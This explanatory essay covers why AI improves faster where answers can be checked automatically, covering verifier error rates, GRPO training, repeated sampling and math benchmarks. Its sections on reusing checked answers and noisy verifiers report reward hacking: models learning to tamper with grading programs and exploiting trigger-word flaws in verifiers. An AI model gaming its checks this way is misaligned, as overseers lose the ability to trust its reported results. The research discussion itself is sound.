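# Why AI accelerates mathematics and coding faster than fields without automatic verifiers

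## What makes an answer easy or hard to check?

Over the past few years, AI systems have improved fastest at work that a machine can check: proofs in a formal language, competition problems with known answers, and computer programs that come with tests. Progress has been slower, or at least much harder to measure, in fields where only people can judge the result and those people often disagree. The usual explanation is that if a computer can tell good answers from bad ones in seconds and at almost no cost, developers can train a model on huge numbers of graded attempts, and researchers can let a model guess thousands of times and keep whatever works. In ethics, by contrast, there is no procedure that all sides accept for telling right answers from wrong ones. How far this explanation holds depends on what it takes to check an answer, which varies more than the phrase "easy to verify" suggests.

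### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier is a procedure that determines whether a proposed answer is right, or how good it is. A teacher's marking of homework is one example. An automatic verifier runs without human judgement, as a sudoku checker does when it confirms that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes in a finished grid holds the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are still in place. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean takes a theorem and proof that someone has written in a formal language and checks that every step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. For programs, the usual verifier is a test suite, a collection of inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should produce.

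A verifier can fail by passing a wrong answer (a false positive) or by rejecting a right one. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it passes, and its true-positive rate is the share of right answers it passes, so a perfect verifier has rates of 0% and 100%. Casting out nines, which checks a long addition by comparing digit sums, never rejects a right answer. But about one random wrong answer in nine passes, and a wrong answer made by swapping two digits of the right one always passes.

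These rates matter more when right answers are rare, so a verifier that works well on easy problems can be close to useless on hard ones. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are right, and the verifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It passes 90 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the answers it passes are wrong. On a harder problem, where only 10 of the 1,000 answers are right, the same verifier passes 9 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so about 85% of the answers it passes are wrong. If a fraction *p* of the answers are right, the share of passed answers that are right is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *t* is the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate.

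A verifier can also have a specification gap, a difference between what it checks and what people wanted. A sudoku checker that ignores the clues would pass any valid grid, including the solution to a different puzzle. A proof assistant can accept a flawless proof of a formal statement that differs from the one the mathematician had in mind. Test suites usually leave a wider gap, because a program can give the right output on every tested input and the wrong output on others. An over-strict test can also reject good code.

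A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post by John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, describes a customer who receives a large chunk of code from a contractor. Tools exist to prove that code meets a formal description, but writing that description can take as much work as writing the code, and the customer may not understand what they want well enough to write it down at all.

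### Wei's "verifier's law"

The AI researcher Jason Wei has turned the link between checking and progress into a slogan. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* he claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution looks like.
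2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded reward: the check can rank solutions from better to worse, where a bare pass or fail could not.

One of Wei's examples is the puzzle of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, worked on packing puzzles like this. The puzzle meets all five conditions, since a computer can immediately confirm that the pieces fit, and a smaller outer hexagon is better. Most tasks with a right answer lack the fifth condition, a graded score, but Wei points out that averaging passes and fails over many examples produces one.

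People can also make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. A competition problem may take hours to solve, and without an answer key a marker might need nearly as long to be sure of the answer. With the key, checking is trivial. Test cases make coding exercises easier to check in the same way. Someone still has to write the key or the tests, which is worth the effort when thousands of attempts will use them but makes little sense for a question that comes up once.

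Wei's law is a researcher's generalisation, not a theorem. It calls two quantities "proportional" without giving units for either, and it requires that a task be possible to solve, so a defender can always attribute a failure to an unsolvable task. His main evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI systems have so far solved most of them. But Wei himself remarks that a benchmark without those conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains hardly any hard-to-check tasks for comparison. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) similarly argues that existing measures of how long a task AI systems can complete contain too few tasks that are hard to evaluate. The law may well be roughly right, but the record of solved benchmarks would look much the same if AI were improving at everything and people could only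 measure part of it.

### Why checking is not always easier than producing

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives an example where the gap is enormous. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but anyone who receives the primes can confirm them in a split second by multiplying. Computer scientists formalize this difference using two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. NP contains those where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check that quickly. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than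 to check.

Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples drawn from it are already favourable cases. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

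One commenter objected to the example, comparing it to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A person can make a twelve-inch pile, and only a borderline pile needs precise instruments. Someone who receives a borderline pile, or an incomprehensible program, can send it back. Wentworth replied that the difficulty goes beyond borderline cases. A producer needs only one answer that works and can choose one they understand, but a verifier must hold up against every possible input, including those designed to fool it. On his account, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes the same asymmetry in security, where an attacker needs a single hole but the person checking must make sure there are none.

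The critics' best point is that a flaw may be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples to this even if they were common, and suggested a contest for obfuscated C code as a place to look for them. A commenter replied that he had looked at entries from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when shown it. Both sides can be right because they are talking about different claims. It is often easy to check that code has a particular hole, but the claim that it has no holes covers everything an attacker might try.

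A producer can sometimes make an answer easier to check by supplying evidence with it. No general method can decide whether a program computes a given function, but checking a formal proof that it does is mechanical. Proof assistants rely on this and accept a claim only with a complete proof. The number of right answers also matters. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that producing an answer gets easier when there are more right ones, since any of them will do, but a verifier still has to separate the barely right from the barely wrong. When only one answer is right, checking cannot be much harder than producing, because a verifier can produce the answer and compare.

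Chess reaches that limit. To confirm that a move is the best one, a player has to show that no other move is better, which means considering every reply the opponent might make, every answer to those replies, and so on. A quick way to confirm a best move would also be a quick way to find one, because a player could run it on each of the few dozen legal moves. Confirming and finding are therefore equally hard, to within a factor of a few dozen. This method doesn't work for sudoku, which has far too many candidate grids to try one by one.

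*Can we solve chess one day* (2010) describes a position, close to one from a game between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov, in which White can force checkmate in 99 moves. The only winning move is a quiet sideways step with the king. The post's two writers admit that neither of them understands it. They know it wins because a computer had already worked out perfect play for endgames of that size, so they can check the move by looking it up. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, a benchmark of 100 positions that each have a single best move, also relies on work done beforehand, since its answer key consists of the moves that the chess engine Stockfish judged best. Grading is instant and as reliable as Stockfish's search.

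The size of the gap between writing and checking answers is partly an empirical question for language models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested it on open-ended frontier mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps, and human annotators provided the reference judgments. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that approved every step without reading it would agree with the annotators on exactly the correct steps and get the same score for both tasks. The higher checking scores mean that the models caught more real errors than they raised false alarms, which is encouraging but still far from reliable checking.

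### Kinds of hard-to-check task

People use "hard to check" to mean several things. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and reliable expert agreement, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. It also considers how well people judge fuzzy tasks, since they can judge some of them well without clear criteria. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, for example, yet people recognise buses easily. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because reviewers will miss the errors.

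Sometimes a good check exists but is expensive. The discussion below *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of a biomedical paper that claims to have found what mediates inflammation during a kind of skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of invented or manipulated data, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to show whether the result is true. Finding out would take more laboratory work, which money can buy.

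Spending more money helps much less when an answer takes a long time to check. Wei observes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but learning whether it benefits a general population would take years. A forecast about 2050 may be impossible to score until that year, even if scoring it is trivial then. Developers who want to train a model on such outcomes must either wait for them or use an earlier measure that only loosely predicts them.

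A check can also be quick but noisy. If a product works only when all 100 workers on it do their part correctly, the worker who built one backup connector learns almost nothing from a failed launch about whether that connector was sound. Repeating a noisy check helps if the errors are random, but not if they are all biased in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues argue that repeated testing has corrected mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Even physicists widely accepted a light-carrying aether through much of the nineteenth century, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905.

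Expert disagreement is a separate problem, since specialists with the same goal and data can still differ over what a result implies. Averaging their opinions gives a usable score, but *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that when a verifier only approximates quality, using it to choose outputs raises their expected quality without guaranteeing the quality of any one output.

Answers are hardest to check when there is no agreed standard for what makes them correct. The discussion of Wentworth's post includes a shopper who wants the fridge that is best by their own long-term values. Even if an AI system formally proved that a certain fridge was best, the shopper couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were right. Moral claims are even harder to check, because people disagree about what would make them correct.

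A task can seem uncheckable when the models attempting it are too weak. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) reports giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade. Anyone judging by those models alone might have wrongly concluded that the task couldn't be checked.

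For typical cases, six sorts of answer compare roughly as follows.

| Answer | Cost of a check | Delay before a verdict | Agreement on the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Very low once the statement is in formal language | Usually seconds to minutes | Near total on validity; people may dispute whether the statement captures the intended theorem |
| Competition answer | Almost nothing with an answer key | None | Near total |
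| Tested code | Low to run the tests, higher to write good ones | Seconds to hours | High on whether the tests pass, lower on whether the code is good |
| Laboratory hypothesis | High: staff, materials, repeat experiments | Weeks to years | Broad on method, weaker on what a result implies |
| Long-range forecast | Low once the date arrives | Years to decades | High if the question is precise |
| Moral claim | Often modest for its logic, variable for its factual premises; no accepted check for the rest | No date settles it | Disputed |

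## How does a cheap check make an AI system better?

Developers use cheap checks in three ways. During training, they can reward a model when its answer passes, which makes similar answers more likely. Once the model is in use, they can let it attempt a problem many times and keep an attempt that passes. They can also save the answers that passed, to train a model on them or build on them in later work.

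Training this way takes a huge number of verdicts. If a training set holds 16,000 problems and the model attempts each one 8 times, one pass through the set requires 128,000 verdicts. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than five years of full-time work, while a program that compares numbers with an answer key would finish in minutes.

### Reward in training

A language model writes an answer one token (a small piece of text) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Reinforcement learning rewards some of the model's answers and adjusts the model so that similar answers become more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier gives the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

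In an older method, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the goal of that method as a high average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. RLVR can use the same formula with a verifier in place of the learned reward, so that training tries to maximise

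*E*[*V*(*x*, *y*)] − *τ* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *x* is a problem from the training set, *y* is an answer written by the model *π*, and *V* is the verifier's result. *E* denotes an average over problems and answers, so with rewards of 0 and 1 the first term is the share of answers that pass. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model *π*₀, and *τ* sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Some developers leave the penalty out, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does to encourage exploration. Either way, a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one.

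A common way to pursue this goal is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier algorithm needed an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect on each problem, because an answer only deserves credit for doing better than expected. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

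*A* = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of 8 answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing answer has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the two passing answers more likely and the other six less likely. If only 1 of the 8 passed, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

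The update also has a brake. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio *ρ* between the token's new probability and its old one, and tries to increase

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With *ε* at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a passing answer from 10% to 12% earns full credit, and raising it further earns nothing more in that update. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out and arrives at the right number, training reinforces the mistakes along with everything else.

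If all 8 attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then 0 (implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all 8 pass. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

A model learns most easily from problems it solves some of the time, because its attempts at them are more likely to include both passes and fails. If each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, about 99% of groups of 8 attempts contain both. This falls to 57% at a 10% chance and under 8% at a 1% chance. Larger groups help. With 64 attempts, a problem with a 1% pass rate yields a mixed group almost half the time, but each group needs eight times as many checks.

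### What training on verdicts achieved

DeepSeekMath's model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GRPO raised its score from 82.9% to 88.2% on the school-level word problems of GSM8K, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder problems of MATH. Much larger gains came a year later with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the same Chinese company. Its developers first trained a version called R1-Zero without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came only from rules that checked whether the answer matched the key or the code ran correctly, and whether the output had the required format.

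R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark and the finished R1 scored 79.8%, according to a press release from Nature Asia. An unsigned online summary, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, identifies the benchmark as the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and gives R1-Zero's score before training as 15.6%. Both systems are now old, but they made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the standard training method for open reasoning models.

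Verifiers can also make new training problems easier to produce. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs that each generate one kind of puzzle and check the answers. Starting from around 100 topic keywords, they produced 418 usable programs and about 16,000 puzzles. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these puzzles raised its score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%, and its average on the 2024 AIME from 9.8% to 14.0%.

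In their comparison of reward sources, rewards from code verifiers improved the Big-Bench Hard score by 14% relative to the starting model. Rewards based on the puzzle-writing model's own answers, worked out without code, improved it by only 4%. A language model can write a correct checker for puzzles that it often gets wrong. For example, one puzzle asks for the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, and its verifier computes the best path and compares it with the submitted answer. This is easy for a short program but hard to do in prose, so not all of the benefit comes from checking being easier than solving.

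### Search at the time of use

A developer can also leave the model as it is and let it try each problem more times. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of being right, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and 300 attempts, this is about 95%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this by drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. They called the share of problems with at least one right answer "coverage". To estimate coverage for *k* attempts, they calculated the chance that *k* answers drawn at random from a larger sample would include at least one right answer.

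On SWE-bench Lite, an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of problems when given one attempt at each and 56% when given 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts from the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than one attempt from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price. Those models are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to their successors.

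Coverage across a set of problems grows more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests, because *p* differs from problem to problem. A few attempts are enough for the easy problems, but the rest may need thousands. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the number of attempts by the same factor. But no practical amount of sampling helps if *p* is close enough to zero. Pythia, a family of small models, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

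These gains depend on someone being able to tell which attempt is right. On SWE-bench Lite, the project's tests show this. For the MATH problems, Brown and colleagues had an answer key, but they also tried choosing answers without it, as a user with a new problem would have to. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 126 of the 128 problems. Without the key, the answers chosen from those attempts were correct for only about 41% of the problems, barely more than with 100 attempts.

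The researchers tried three ways of choosing an answer: the most common one, the one a separate scoring model rated highest, and a mixture of both. Taking the most common answer misses a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. The scoring model could in principle have found it, because the reasoning behind right answers was usually sound. When the researchers read 105 correct solutions to the easier GSM8K problems, they judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. But the scoring model wasn't good enough at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

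### How many of the passed answers are right?

Most verifiers lie somewhere between an answer key and a poor scoring model. With *q* for the share of all answers that are right, *s* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of passed answers that are right is again

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If 1% of the answers are right and the verifier passes 95% of those, the result depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

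| False-positive rate | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% |

In the bottom row, *s* and *f* are equal. The check passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the passed answers are no more likely to be right than the full set of answers. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *s*/*f*. If those odds start at 1 to 99, the check has to pass right answers at 99 times the rate of wrong ones just to give a passed answer an even chance of being right.

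More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't improve the share of passing answers that are right, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With 300 attempts and a false-positive rate of 20%, about 3 right answers pass along with 59 wrong ones. With 3,000 attempts, there would be ten times as many of each.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this ceiling on two sets of short programming exercises, each with an original version that has few tests and an extended version that has many more. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. They collected at least 200 attempts per exercise on one set and 50 on the other. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also converted fractions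 to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced these false positives more often than stronger ones. For several of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts, even if computing were free.

Stroebl and colleagues then weighed the harm from wrong programs that pass against the benefit from correct ones. When they assumed that a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined this way. When they assumed greater harm, it was sometimes zero. Further attempts do harm because a model solves the easy exercises early, and a pass on the remaining hard ones is more likely to be false. When mistakes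 were assumed to do little harm, the best number varied a lot between models, and the researchers could not explain why.

The results of Brown and colleagues and Stroebl and colleagues are compatible, though they appear to conflict. Brown and colleagues counted a program as right if it passed the benchmark's tests, so their totals include any wrong programs that passed. They also found that tests could reject correct programs, since those for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent verdicts on the same program. Stroebl and colleagues used exercises with unusually thin tests, and they exempt proof checkers from their argument because a checker does not pass an invalid proof. Their ceiling on repeated sampling rises as the tests improve. The gains from repeated sampling therefore depend mostly on the verifier, and more attempts help only up to a point.

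### Reusing checked answers

Developers can save the answers that pass the check and use them to improve performance on other problems. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers, and the developers discard the failures and train a model to imitate the rest. This method is simpler than GRPO, but the model learns nothing from the failures.

DeepSeek-R1 combined both. Its developers began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, because R1-Zero had tended to mix languages and write hard-to-follow text. They then applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, had the improved model generate new answers, and kept the best. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* puts the resulting training set at about 800,000 examples, including some unrelated to reasoning. The developers finished with another round of reinforcement learning, with some rewards based on human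 preferences.

When a model is trained on answers that a verifier accepted, the training set includes the wrong answers it accepted by mistake. If 1% of answers are right, and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, about five of every six saved answers will be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues therefore suspect that weak models with imperfect verifiers can't produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model, though they did not test this.

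Even a small amount of bad training data can lead a model to cheat. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models learned to imitate saved answers before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of those answers were examples of cheating, which involved tampering with the grading program. Two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Removing the cheating examples from the saved answers eliminated the problem.

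Checked results can also be reused. Once a proof assistant has accepted a lemma, anyone can use it in a longer proof without reading its proof, and programmers treat a well-tested library in much the same way. But if a result depends on 100 earlier ones, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. If each has a 99.99% chance, it rises to about 99%. A check that is reliable enough for answering a single question may therefore not be reliable enough for work that builds on many earlier results.

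### What a noisy verifier does to training

Verifier errors affect training differently from search. Suppose a verifier errs at random, and that over many attempts right answers earn an average reward of *s* and wrong answers earn *f*. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves a signal proportional to *s* − *f*, and then divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the signal. If *s* equals *f*, there is no signal, and if *s* is smaller than *f*, training pushes the model towards wrong answers.

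Search depends on the ratio between the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers (*s*) and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (*f*), while training depends on the difference between them. A verifier with *s* = 95% and *f* = 20% is nearly useless for picking out a one-in-a-hundred answer, but it keeps three quarters of the training signal. Random false positives fall on a different wrong answer each time, so they roughly cancel out over a long training run. They still slow learning, and a developer with a fixed budget may use it up before the model catches up with one trained on an error-free verifier.

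Gupta and Joshi report several experiments that fit this account. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on 500 problems from MATH, compared with 75.85% when the verdicts were correct. When they reversed half the verdicts, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

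Not all models tolerate such errors, though. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed only 30%. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, although part of that loss may have occurred because they switched off GRPO's clipping.

Verifier errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that they had altered to pass wrong answers containing a trigger, such as a particular word. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because using it earned too little reward.

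GRPO can reward a trick that fools the verifier only after the model produces it by chance, as with a right answer. A verifier's overall error rate, measured before training, can therefore be misleading. A mistake does harm only if the model finds it, and even a rare one is ruinous if the model can then exploit it at will. Faulty tests in a real set of programming exercises did little harm. They inflated the reward during training but barely changed accuracy on other exercises.

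Rejecting correct answers does less damage but is very common. A checker that compares text may not recognise that "0.5" and "1/2" are equal. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Xu and colleagues found that repairing such errors raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. Models sometimes adapt to the checker. When Egashira and colleagues used one that rejected answers in English, the model switched to Chinese.

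### Why random rewards sometimes work

According to the formula, a model should learn nothing from a verifier that assigns rewards at random, because *s* and *f* are then equal. But Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its accuracy on the same 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME.

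Researchers have proposed competing explanations. Shao and colleagues think the clipping step is responsible. Even when the rewards average out to zero, clipping can bias the updates towards what the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason in a style resembling computer code, which works well on MATH.

Wu and colleagues think the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems it could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues disagree with both this explanation and the one based on clipping. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, find gains in other model families too, and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model.

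Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Memorisation seems the most natural explanation for a gain that mostly disappears on newer problems, but it does not explain the gains in other families, if Chen and colleagues are right about them.

Whatever the cause, the finding weakens a lot of earlier evidence. A rise in score after RLVR does not show that correct verdicts produced it, unless the researchers also ran the same training with random verdicts. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, though not all used the version that may have memorised MATH.

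### New abilities or sharper old ones?

If random rewards can bring out good answers, perhaps the model could already produce them. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Verma (2026) takes the second view in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". DeepSeek's description of R1 suggests that the model gained new abilities. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports the company's claim that rewarding correct answers led the model to learn its own strategies, such as verifying its work.

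GRPO's design supports the sharpening view, at least at the start of training. A problem on which every attempt fails provides no training signal, so training can only strengthen answers that the model already produces. Repeated sampling also suggests that a model can already solve a surprisingly wide range of problems before RLVR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 126 of 128 MATH problems correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts. If RLVR had later raised that model's single-attempt score to 90%, every problem it solved might have been one it could already solve with enough attempts.

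But "within reach" depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability will solve everything if it has unlimited attempts. By that standard, training could never add an ability. In practice, though, a model that needs a million attempts to find a proof cannot find it, and if training reduces that number to two, most people would say the model has learned something.

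Small improvements on each step can also add up to a large improvement on a long task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises its reliability to 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time, even though it could already do every step some of the time. Many groups of attempts at the longer task now contain both successes and failures, so GRPO can train on it directly, and the model can then move on to harder tasks. How far this can continue is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether developers can supply problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

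A useful test would compare coverage before and after training, with many attempts per problem, on problems the model cannot have memorised. Single-attempt scores, such as R1-Zero's 77.9%, can't distinguish the two views because both predict that these scores will rise. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained on their own most common answers, with no outside verifier. Their single-attempt accuracy held steady or rose, even though they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Training with a real verifier may not cause such losses, but only a comparison over many attempts would show whether it does.

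## How much has AI sped up mathematics, and what did checking contribute?

How people check an AI system's mathematics depends on its form. If a problem has a known final answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it. If the model writes a formal proof, a proof assistant can check every step. If it writes a proof in ordinary prose, as mathematicians normally do, someone has to read it. AI systems have improved quickly at all three since 2024, even though prose proofs have no automatic verifier. So proof assistants can't be the only reason for the progress, but they have had a large effect on which results mathematicians believe.

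### Problems with a known answer

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original math problems whose answers a program can check against a key. Epoch AI, which runs it, released the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a later version with 43 problems.

These two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, and the best model scored far below that. But the corrections do show that automatic checking depends on people writing a correct answer key.

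An answer key also limits a test to problems that someone has already solved. Epoch gave Astra a fixed budget to work on 68 open problems from the hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and Astra solved 2. A bigger budget might have helped. Open problems are also harder than they look, because mathematicians have already solved the easy ones.

### Searching for formal proofs

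In Lean, a proof can be a series of commands. After each one, Lean either reports an error or shows what remains to prove, so a program searching for a proof can check each step. An early system from OpenAI worked this way. On one problem, the model restated the claim so that it only had to find a number *x* at which *f*(*x*) differs from *ax* + *b*. It proposed *x* = 0, and a built-in Lean arithmetic routine finished the proof. The system proved textbook exercises, problems from American school competitions, and two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

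AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, turned this kind of search into a training loop. Its developers had a language model translate many ordinary problems into Lean. Another model searched for a proof or disproof of each one and trained on those it found before the next round. For a hard contest problem, AlphaProof could also generate variations and train on those first.

This loop works even when many translations are wrong. A mistranslated practice problem is usually still a precise statement, so Lean can check a proof of it. People translated the contest problems by hand, because a mistranslated one would have been useless. AlphaProof and a companion system, AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems in 2024, enough for a silver medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

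Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues later ran what they call the first large-scale test of this approach on open problems, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They turned to formal proofs because language models are getting better at mathematical reasoning but make too many mistakes for researchers to rely on them.

### Proofs in prose

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. It worked under contest time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It had no access to tools, including Lean, as a post in the Lean community's chat archive (2025) pointed out. Three former medallists graded the proofs. OpenAI announced the score before anyone had independently confirmed it.

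A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said on a podcast that Olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes him as saying, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." Three people can grade a handful of proofs, but reinforcement learning can require hundreds of thousands of grades.

OpenAI has not explained where the verdicts used to train its Olympiad model came from. Its researcher Jerry Tworek said that OpenAI had done very little Olympiad-specific work on the model, and that the same reinforcement learning system had produced a model that came second in a programming contest. The Olympiad model may therefore have learned to reason on tasks a machine could check, then applied that skill to prose proofs. Or OpenAI may have found a way for a model to grade prose proofs well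 enough to train on the grades. The second would be much better news for fields without automatic verifiers.

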